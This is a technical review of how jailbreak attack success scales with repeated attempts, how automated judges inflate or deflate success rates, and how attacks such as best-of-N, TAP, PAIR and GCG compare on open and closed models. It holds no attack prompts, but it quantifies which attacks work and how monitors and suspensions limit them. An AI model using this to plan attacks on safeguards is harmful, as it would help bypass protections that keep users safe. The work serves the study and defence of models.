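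Repetition also helps other kinds of attack succeed against newer closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes an adaptive attack, which it groups with white-box attacks that transfer to other models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, this attack succeeded 11.9% of the time with one query and on 44% of requests within the study's full query limit. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 4.5% and 9%.

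*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The researchers trained an attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra, then used it without further training on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The attacker model succeeded on 2.9% of tasks with one attempt and 7.3% with ten. If every task had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the rate after ten attempts would have been about 25%. The much smaller rise suggests that a few tasks were easy to attack and most were very hard.

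## Why success over repeated attempts looks like a power law

The power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to best-of-N sampling is a surprising result for a method that mostly repeats itself. If every attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is

(1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. For p = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. But on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests for which every attempt had failed fell only from 59% after 100 attempts to 37% after 1,000.

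*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the power law to differences between requests. The chance p varies widely from one request to the next, and an average of many exponential curves with different rates can follow a power law. Later studies accept this explanation but disagree about the exact law, which matters for forecasting success over more attempts than can be tested.

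### How averaging slows the fall

Suppose one request has a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt and another has 0.1%. The chance that all of the first 100 attempts fail is 0.003% for the first request and 90% for the second. The average failure rate is 45%, nearly all of it from the second request. If both requests had the average chance of about 5% per attempt, the failure rate would be 0.6%.

A large set of requests behaves the same way over a wider range of attempts. The easy requests succeed early, and later successes come from harder ones. Each request's chance of success per attempt stays the same, but the requests that have not yet succeeded are harder on average.

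Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the best-of-N data for 159 HarmBench requests and on repeated attempts at 128 maths problems by a family of small open models. In both, the curve for each item fell exponentially, while the average usually followed a power law. The evidence from individual curves is weaker for the jailbreaks, because Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, so each estimate of p rests on at most one success.

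### Deriving the power law

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies between requests. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α is small, many requests have p close to 0.

The average failure rate after N attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^N f(p) from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) in the density, so the result is another Beta function:

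failure rate = B(α, β+N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

For large N, the last ratio is close to N^(−α). This is easiest to see when α is a whole number, because the ratio is then 1 divided by α factors that are each close to N. Therefore

failure rate ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR) instead of the failure rate. If the failure rate is x, then ASR = 1 − x and

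−log(1 − x) = x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …

When x is small, the later terms hardly matter, and −log(ASR) follows nearly the same power law, with b ≈ α.

### A worked example

If α = 0.3 and β = 3, the mean of p is α/(α+β), or 9%, but p is below about 2.7% for half the requests. The constant Γ(3.3)/Γ(3) is 1.34, so the failure rate after N attempts is about 1.34 N^(−0.3).

| Attempts per request | Failure rate | −log(ASR) | ASR |
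|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.337 | 0.411 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.169 | 0.185 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 92% |

The exact expression differs from these values by at most 0.3 percentage points. If every request had the mean 9% chance of success per attempt, the failure rate after 100 attempts would be below 0.01%.

The Beta distribution also shows how much harder the remaining requests are. Among requests that have failed N times, the average chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α+β+N). This falls from 9% on the first attempt to 0.3% after 100 failures and 0.03% after 1,000.

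The probability of failure falls slowly for an attacker who wants an answer to a particular request. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a request at random for each attempt and wants any harmful answer. Each attempt then succeeds with the mean probability across requests, and the probability that all N attempts fail is [β/(α+β)]^N, which falls exponentially. In the example, this attacker would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer within 100 attempts, even though a third of the requests would still fail after 100 attempts each.

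### The hardest requests set the exponent

The power law does not require an exact Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that −log(ASR) follows a power law with exponent b at large N if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. With such a density, the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. If b = 0.3, about half as many requests have p below 0.01% as below 0.1%.

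If p never falls below some minimum, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially with more attempts. This explains an exception in the best-of-N data, where the ASR on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to this model had succeeded within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests.

The theory explains the curves best where the ASR is high. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ASR was 11% after 100 attempts and 50% after 10,000, so −log(ASR) was well above the failure rate. The exponent is 0.25 for −log(ASR) but only 0.13 for the failure rate. The theorem concerns large N and does not explain why −log(ASR) already nearly follows a power law at such low success rates.

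Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers create the spread of p by choosing items that are neither all easy nor all hard. They also suspect selection bias, because a neat power law attracts more interest than a messy curve. If they are right, the exponent depends on the set of requests as well as the model, and it could differ for a set of only the developer's most heavily guarded topics.

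They also use the distribution to estimate the exponent. Their method treats a request with no successes in n attempts as having a success probability between 0 and 1/n, and fits a distribution that puts the right share of requests in that range. On synthetic data, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a straight line. On the real jailbreak data, where the true exponent is unknown, the two methods gave broadly similar estimates.

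### Forecasts with a fixed exponent

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta account into a forecasting method. They make n attempts on every request, count the successes on each, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then extend the measured ASR@n to a larger budget N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) (n/N)^α

In the worked example, ASR@100 is 66.3%. The formula gives 1 − 0.337 × 10^(−0.3) for 1,000 attempts, or 83%.

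The data cover three attacks on 159 HarmBench requests: random text changes, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and a reasoning model trained to write jailbreaks. The attacks targeted GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and two automated judges scored the responses. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were far more accurate than the simpler method's, which assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

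The method does not need a large benchmark. The average error was 1.7 points with 159 requests, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Feng and colleagues also ran the calculation in reverse, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many would be needed for an ASR of 95%. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. They write that a small α makes risk grow quickly with N, but in their formula the failure rate falls as N^(−α), so a small α makes risk grow slowly.

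The exponent varied widely between attacks on the same model. On GPT-4.1 mini, the suffix attack's failure rate fell from 33% to 25% between 200 and 1,000 attempts, which implies an exponent of about 0.18. Over the same range, the failure rate of the random text changes fell from 17% to 7%, which implies an exponent of about 0.5. The suffix attack was stronger at a single attempt, but the text changes overtook it by 15 attempts. Ranking attacks by their success at one attempt can therefore give the wrong order for an attacker who tries many times.

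Nine of the 12 main forecasts were below the true ASR, two were above it and one was exact. This is only weak evidence of bias, because most of the errors were small and the 12 cases share the same requests. But underestimates are what one would expect if the true exponent rises as N grows.

### A crossover to exponential behaviour

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change the form of the law. They sampled repeated replies to harmful requests, first without any attack and then with text from two automated attacks added to the prompt. One attack was the gradient-based suffix method of Zou and colleagues. Without an attack, the failure rate followed a power law, but with one it could gain an exponential factor:

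failure rate ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

Here C, ν and μ are constants, and μ = 0 gives the power law. The extra factor appears when even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success, p_min, with e^(−μ) = 1 − p_min. If p_min is 1%, the factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000. On this account, a strong attack gives every request at least this minimum chance, while a weak one leaves some requests with almost no chance of success.

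Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral 7B as the judge. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, the benchmarks included AdvBench and HarmBench, and the behaviour was qualitatively consistent across models. The researchers' summary presents fitted curves but no forecasts, so it has no prediction errors to compare with those of Feng and colleagues.

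The exponential factor did not appear in every model. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law, but the curve for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. They suggest that the power law persists on stronger models. The evidence is thin because it comes from one such model, but it gives no reason to expect exponential growth on well-defended closed models.

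### An exponent that drifts

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent and that p follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. Very hard requests would then be much rarer than under a Beta distribution. The table compares the worked example with Biroli's log-normal fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the median p is 1.2%.

| Chance per attempt | Share of requests, Beta example | Share of requests, log-normal fit |
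|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 37% | 45% |
| Below 0.1% | 19% | 8% |
| Below 0.01% | 9% | 0.3% |

Under the Beta distribution, each tenfold step halves the share. Under the log-normal one, the first step divides it by about six and the second by about 25. An attacker who keeps going therefore runs out of hard requests faster than a power law predicts. If log p has mean −m and standard deviation σ, the exponent at large N grows roughly as

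(log N − m) / σ²

In Biroli's data, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within several hundred, without levelling off.

Biroli tested forecasts by attacking two Qwen models with 400 AdvBench requests and up to 10,000 altered versions of each. Fits to a separate run with 100 altered versions of each request predicted the share of requests still unbroken. The log-normal law's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta method. The log-normal law was also more accurate with a stricter judge and when two judges had to agree.

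This comparison is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the method doesn't reduce the number of replies needed for a test. Biroli sampled 300 replies to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 replies per request, to predict the result of 10,000 attempts.

The two studies also measure error on different scales. In one case, Feng and colleagues predicted an ASR of 99.71% when the true value was 99.97%. The error was only 0.26 percentage points, but the predicted share of unbroken requests was about ten times too high. Percentage points are more useful for judging predictions of how many requests an attacker will break, and error factors are more useful for judging predictions about the hardest requests.

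### Can a finite dataset create the crossover?

Biroli offers another explanation for the exponential behaviour that Halder and colleagues observed. Any benchmark is finite, so it has a hardest request. Once N is large enough to break nearly all the others, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on that request and falls exponentially. A larger benchmark is likely to have a harder hardest request, so this happens at a larger N. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, larger subsets followed the population curve up to a larger N.

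The crossover can also depend on the judge. A lenient judge counted at least 90 successes in 10,000 attempts for every request to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and exponential behaviour began at about 100 attempts. With a stricter judge, five requests never succeeded, and the crossover estimated from the fitted law was at about 20,000 attempts. Some of the apparent minimum chance of success may therefore come from false positives.

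Biroli's explanation fits the contrast that Halder and colleagues found between weak and strong attacks, because a strong attack raises p on the hardest request, so the crossover occurs at a small enough N to observe. The two accounts predict different results with many more requests. If a strong attack gives every possible request a minimum chance of success, the crossover should stop moving once the benchmark is large enough, but if the crossover comes from the size of the benchmark, it should keep moving to larger N. Biroli's subsets favour the benchmark-size explanation, but they come from different experiments and contain at most 400 requests.

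### What the closed-model data can settle

Biroli's experiments use open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments require access to the weights. Biroli tested ordinary character changes on one 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 altered versions of each of 100 requests. The evidence for drift up to 10,000 attempts therefore comes from white-box attacks on small models.

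Hughes and colleagues' best-of-N results provide a rough check on larger closed models. The table gives the exponent of the failure rate over two ranges, calculated from their rounded ASR figures.

| Target model | 100 to 1,000 attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.20 | 0.23 |
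| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The exponent rose on every model except Claude 3 Opus, where false alarms from the judge had ended some of the runs early. A rising exponent fits Biroli's account, but a Beta distribution can also produce one. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent starts near zero and approaches α only once N is much larger than β, which can take thousands of attempts if nearly all requests have a very low p. The bootstrapping also distorts the figures at smaller budgets. These data are not enough to distinguish between the two distributions. With only 159 requests, a single unbroken one is 0.6% of the total, so the far end of the curve cannot be measured.

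The choice of distribution makes little practical difference when forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000. It matters more over longer ranges. There, a fixed exponent will probably understate the attacker's success if every request can be broken and the attempts stay independent.

### Requests that cannot be broken

Both the Beta and the log-normal distribution assume that every request has some chance of success, so both predict that the ASR will eventually reach 100%. On a real system, some requests may have p = 0. Feng and colleagues allow for this by setting aside a share π of unbreakable requests:

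ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α))

The ASR then levels off at 1 − π. With π = 10%, the worked example gives 60%, 75% and 82% at the three budgets instead of 66%, 83% and 92%.

A short test cannot measure π. A request with p = 0.01% fails on all of 100 attempts 99% of the time, so it looks the same as an impossible one. Even after 10,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 of the 159 requests had never succeeded, and these could be either impossible or just very unlikely to succeed. If all 35 are impossible, the ASR will stay at 78% however long the attack runs. The fitted power law, which assumes that none are, predicts 88% after 100,000 attempts.

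Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They made 100 attempts per request on open-weight models and had to add a group with p = 0, because a large share of the requests never succeeded. Even then, the Beta distribution fitted poorly because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, many others succeeded only rarely, and too few fell in between. Their attack combined several techniques, so a distribution that suits simple text changes may not suit stronger attacks.

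Monitors are one likely source of unbreakable requests. If a monitor blocks every answer on some topic, p is zero for those requests and more attempts won't help. A monitor that misses answers at random has a much weaker effect. Suppose it stops 99% of the answers that would otherwise succeed, independently each time. This divides every p by 100, so 10,000 attempts achieve about as much as 100 would without the monitor. In the worked example, the attacker would still break about 66% of the requests. A test in which every attempt is blocked may not reveal which kind of monitor is in place.

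### Attempts that depend on each other

The formulas also require independent attempts. Repeated replies to the same altered prompt are not independent, because some altered prompts work far better than others. Biroli shows that M replies to one altered prompt are at least as likely to all fail as single replies to M separately altered prompts. In the extreme case where a given prompt always gets the same reply, sending 1,000 prompts ten times each would use 10,000 calls but provide only 1,000 independent attempts. The ASR in the worked example would then be 83%, not 92%.

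PAIR and TAP use earlier replies to write later prompts, so p may also rise during a search, or fall if the attacker model gets stuck. Biroli excludes such attacks from the log-normal account. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) instead treats each attack as an optimization with limited computation. It measures the progress of four kinds of attack, including ones that refine their own prompts, against the number of arithmetic operations used.

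### Safeguards that change during the attack

A closed model's developer can also respond while an attack is under way, by updating a monitor, changing the model or suspending the account. The chance of success then differs from one attempt to the next, and the chance that all N fail becomes

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If p starts at 1% and the developer's changes halve it after every 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails never falls below about 13%. With p fixed at 1%, that chance would reach 13% after about 200 attempts and keep falling towards zero.

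If the developer in the worked example suspends the attacker's account after 50 attempts on each request, the ASR is about 59%. The values for 1,000 and 10,000 attempts then apply only to an attacker who can continue from other accounts. An update can also make a model easier to break, as happened with one attack between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An exponent fitted before such a change cannot be used to predict the success rate afterwards.

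## Comparing methods with the same judge, budget and access

Hughes and colleagues report that best-of-N sampling succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, and Mehrotra and colleagues report 94% for TAP on the same model. These figures cannot be used to rank the attacks, because best-of-N had up to 10,000 attempts per request while TAP had a few hundred, people reviewed the best-of-N successes while GPT-4 judged TAP's, and the requests came from different sets. A fair comparison uses the same judge, budget and requests for both attacks. To estimate how much stolen weights would help an attacker, researchers also have to run white-box and black-box attacks on the same model, and few have done so.

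### Keyword, model, rubric and human judges

The simplest judge searches a reply for phrases typical of refusals and counts a success if it finds none. This takes almost no computation, but it does not check whether the reply answers the request. Some studies instead use a classifier trained to recognize harmful replies, or a general chat model that follows a written scoring rubric. Human review is the usual standard for checking the other judges, although it is slow and reviewers do not always agree.

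Nguyen and colleagues used three automated judges to score eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 AdvBench requests per model. The judges were a keyword list, a trained classifier, and the chat model Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks, averaged across the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
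| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (gradient-based suffixes) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the keyword list and the least successful according to the rubric. In 31 of 50 cases, Vicuna just translated the request back into English. The keyword list counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker.

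No judge was consistently the strictest. The classifier rejected every reply to the fictional scenarios, while the rubric accepted more than a third of them. Persuasive rewriting did best under the rubric, but Qwen3-30B had also written those prompts, which may have influenced its scores. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so they could not determine which judge was right.

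The judges also gave different results for the 100 replies that Llama 2 gave to each unchanged request. At least one reply counted as a success for 100% of requests under the keyword list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. An informal manual check found about 42%. Some replies that passed the keyword test were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed the rubric to measure how useful a reply would be to an attacker. The judge decides whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

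score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity (converted to 0.75) and 2 for convincingness (converted to 0.25) scores the average, 0.5, which just misses the threshold that Nguyen and colleagues set for success.

To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks and took the median rating for each reply. The table compares several automated judges with these human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks by effectiveness on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

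| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Rating instructions from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching overstated success by nearly half the scoring scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. The HarmBench classifier did almost as well as the two StrongREJECT judges, even though the test came from the StrongREJECT paper and used that paper's own requests.

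The result applies to the rubric with GPT-4o mini as the judge model, and a newer model can apply the same rubric very differently. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that the rubric's precision and recall both fell to zero with GPT-5.1, so the judge did not correctly identify a single success. *JailMeter* attributes this to the rubric's demanding standard, which a more capable model applies more strictly. Most other judging methods in the same test improved with stronger models. A StrongREJECT score therefore means little unless the judge model is named, and the 2.7% for translation attacks comes from a combination of rubric and judge model that nobody had validated.

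Judges with similar precision can produce very different success rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of its flagged replies that were real successes) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of real successes that it flagged). Three chat-model judges had similar or higher precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Recall divided by precision gives the number of replies a judge flags per real success, so for every 100 real successes, the classifier would flag about 117 replies and the chat model with the lowest recall would flag only six or seven.

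### Small errors accumulate over many attempts

For single replies, Nguyen and colleagues write the reported success rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose TPR is 90% and FPR is 1%. If α is 50%, false alarms make up about 1% of the reported successes. If α is 2%, they make up 35%. The same judge's reported successes are therefore much less reliable on a well-defended model.

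Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false positive. With K attempts per request and independent errors, a judge with false positive rate FPR will wrongly flag at least one reply as a successful jailbreak with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)^K. The table applies this formula to a model that never complies.

| Replies wrongly flagged | ASR@20 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
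| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. It may repeatedly misjudge responses on one topic and make no mistakes on another, in which case the number of requests with at least one false success grows more slowly than in the table.

Ordinary test sets are too small to show that a judge is accurate enough for 1,000 attempts per request. To keep false successes below 1% of requests, the judge must wrongly flag no more than about one reply in 100,000 as a success. A judge that made no mistakes on 1,361 labelled failures could still have an error rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, it would produce false successes on nearly 90% of requests after 1,000 attempts.

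A judge's error rate can also be far higher on a labelled test set than on ordinary refusals. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 replies labelled by three experts, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the failures and missed 7% of the successes. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% and missed 47%, and they chose it for the 2024 revision of their paper because they considered false alarms the worse error. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% of all refusals, it would have counted a jailbreak on nearly every request within PAIR's 90 calls. But on Claude 2 it counted none on 100 requests. That implies about 9,000 replies without a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate on those replies was probably below 0.03%. Judges seem to make most of their mistakes on borderline replies, which are common in labelled test sets but rare when a model plainly refuses.

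Attacks that produce many borderline replies gain the most from a judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open-weight models. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and best-of-N gained disproportionately from false alarms. The human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the audit leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Its accuracy figures therefore do not apply to judges in general, but flagged replies determine the success rate of best-of-N.

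The paper suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. A reported ASR of 80% and a precision of 60% would give a corrected ASR of 48%. This removes false alarms but does not add the successes the judge missed. It also treats a request as unbroken if the judge flagged a reply by mistake, even when a later attempt would have worked. Another suggestion is to collect several flagged replies per request before counting a success. Hughes and colleagues instead read every flagged reply, which is practical even with 10,000 attempts because nobody has to read the refusals.

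### Compliance without useful help

A model can comply with a request and still give a poor answer. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a translation attack's published 43% success rate on GPT-4 and found the replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable, but they could not test this with ordinary harmful requests because a bad answer might instead come from partial reluctance.

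Two experiments on 37 jailbreaks separated their effect on refusals from their effect on answer quality. The first applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak itself. The second applied them to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

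Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, and then jailbroke the models. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think as long as possible. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher, and the stronger models decoded ciphers that Haiku could not. One recent automated black-box attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy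 by 2%.

For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues used the best of ten ways of asking the question. A determined attacker might do the same, but picking the highest of ten scores also makes the loss look slightly smaller than it is. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and a preliminary test on a longer task, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, found an average loss of 40%. Multiple-choice accuracy may therefore understate how much jailbreaks degrade long, complicated work. Even so, the evidence from 2024 and 2025 that jailbroken answers are often useless is a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

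An attacker can also choose among jailbreaks. Most of the 37 that Souly and colleagues tested scored poorly, but PAIR and persuasive rewriting did well. When they took the best reply to each request across all 37, the average scores were 0.95 to 0.99 on three models. The StrongREJECT judge both selected and scored those replies, so the averages include some of its mistakes, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain scores this high.

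### Equal numbers of target calls

Changing the budget can reorder attacks as easily as changing the judge. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a fictional-scenario attack one attempt per request and a rewriting attack five streams of up to five rounds. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed the fictional-scenario attack five attempts and rewriting only one stream, the fictional-scenario attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. Cutting the streams also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

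He and colleagues compared 11 published attacks at every budget from 1 to 100 target calls. They used Llama Guard 4 as the judge and, for attacks that need an attacker model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%). The next table gives ASR@B on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over GPT-4o and four open-weight models.

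| Target calls (B) | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 29.8% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 47.8% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 54.4% | 78.6% |

TAP has a higher success rate than best-of-N with few calls, but the two are level at 30 calls. TAP does better early because its attacker model rewrites the whole request and its judge removes off-topic prompts before they reach the target. Best-of-N only alters characters at random, so its early attempts are weaker, but its success rate keeps rising with more calls.

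PAIR's figures are probably too low. He and colleagues seem to have run it as a single chain of up to 100 rounds, but its designers recommend 30 streams of three rounds and found that very long chains get stuck. PAIR's 0.8% success rate with one call is also surprising, since at that point TAP differs from it mainly in checking that prompts stay on topic. The code for the two attacks came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap.

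The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for each target after 100 calls, on HarmBench:

| Target model | TAP | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 74.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 58.0% | 41.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 22.5% | 30.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 85.0% | 78.5% | 54.5% |

Best-of-N's high average comes from the open-weight models, especially OpenAI's two GPT-oss models. He et al. describe these two models' refusals as highly uniform, which would give TAP and PAIR little feedback. On GPT-4o, best-of-N scored 30 points lower than TAP.

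TAP also did better on three newer closed models. He and colleagues allowed 20 calls on the JailbreakBench requests and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the top score. TAP reached 50% on GPT-5, 12% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while best-of-N reached 7%, 2% and 12%. TAP therefore beat best-of-N on all four closed models at the largest equal budget tested. Best-of-N might overtake TAP with thousands of attempts, since a TAP search ends when its tree reaches the maximum depth. No test at that scale has compared the two on a closed model.

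The judge may account for some of best-of-N's success at 100 calls. He and colleagues do not report checking Llama Guard 4's decisions by hand, and false alarms help best-of-N more than other attacks. On GPT-oss-120B, best-of-N led TAP by only 36% to 31% after 20 calls with GPT-4o as judge. Both the budget and the judge changed, so this result cannot show how much of the larger lead at 100 calls came from the judge.

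Even the ranking of target models can depend on the judge. TAP's success rate was seven points higher on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its average StrongREJECT score was higher on Claude, at 0.58 compared with 0.51. The difference in success rates is small enough to be sampling error, but the scores also suggest that many of Claude's replies were partly helpful and fell short of the top score.

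### Attacker calls and computation

Counting only target calls misses the work an attack does elsewhere, so He and colleagues separately counted attacker calls, the replies generated by the attacker model. Best-of-N makes no attacker calls. TAP averaged about 45 per request to GPT-5, although it was limited to 20 target calls.

Attacks can often make fewer calls to the target model by making more calls to the attacker model, or the reverse. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls per request. TAP needed 8 target calls but averaged 16.6 attacker calls. ReNeLLM, which may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, needed one target call and 17.5 attacker calls. Someone worried about losing an account would prefer ReNeLLM because it sends the target fewer prompts, but PAIR might be better for someone short of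 computing power.

Compute-based accounting, as in the scaling analysis by Wang and colleagues, combines all this work into one number by adding up the estimated arithmetic operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge, plus those used to compute gradients. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for every token it processes, so a call to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much compute as an equally long call to a 7-billion-parameter one.

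Outsiders cannot calculate how much computation an attack on a closed model uses. He et al. also object that the resources an attack uses are not interchangeable. Two attacks may use the same amount of computation, but one may send the target a single prompt while the other sends a hundred and risks suspension. This objection is convincing for attacks on a deployed model, but not for attacks on a stolen copy that the thief runs privately. Queries to that copy carry no risk of detection, so computation is a better measure of the resources used.

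### Gradient and black-box attacks on the same model

Few published tests have run white-box and black-box attacks on the same model. Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with GCG, the gradient-based suffix search of Zou and colleagues, on two open models. Both attacks used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Target model | PAIR (black-box) | GCG (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
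| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% |

Successful PAIR attacks took an average of 10 calls to Vicuna and 56 to Llama-2, while GCG tested about 256,000 candidate suffixes per request (500 steps with 512 candidates each). GCG took 1.8 hours per request on one high-end graphics processor and PAIR took 34 seconds through an API, so the gap in time was much smaller, at about 190 to 1. Testing a suffix takes much less computation than generating a full reply, so query counts overstate the difference in computation.

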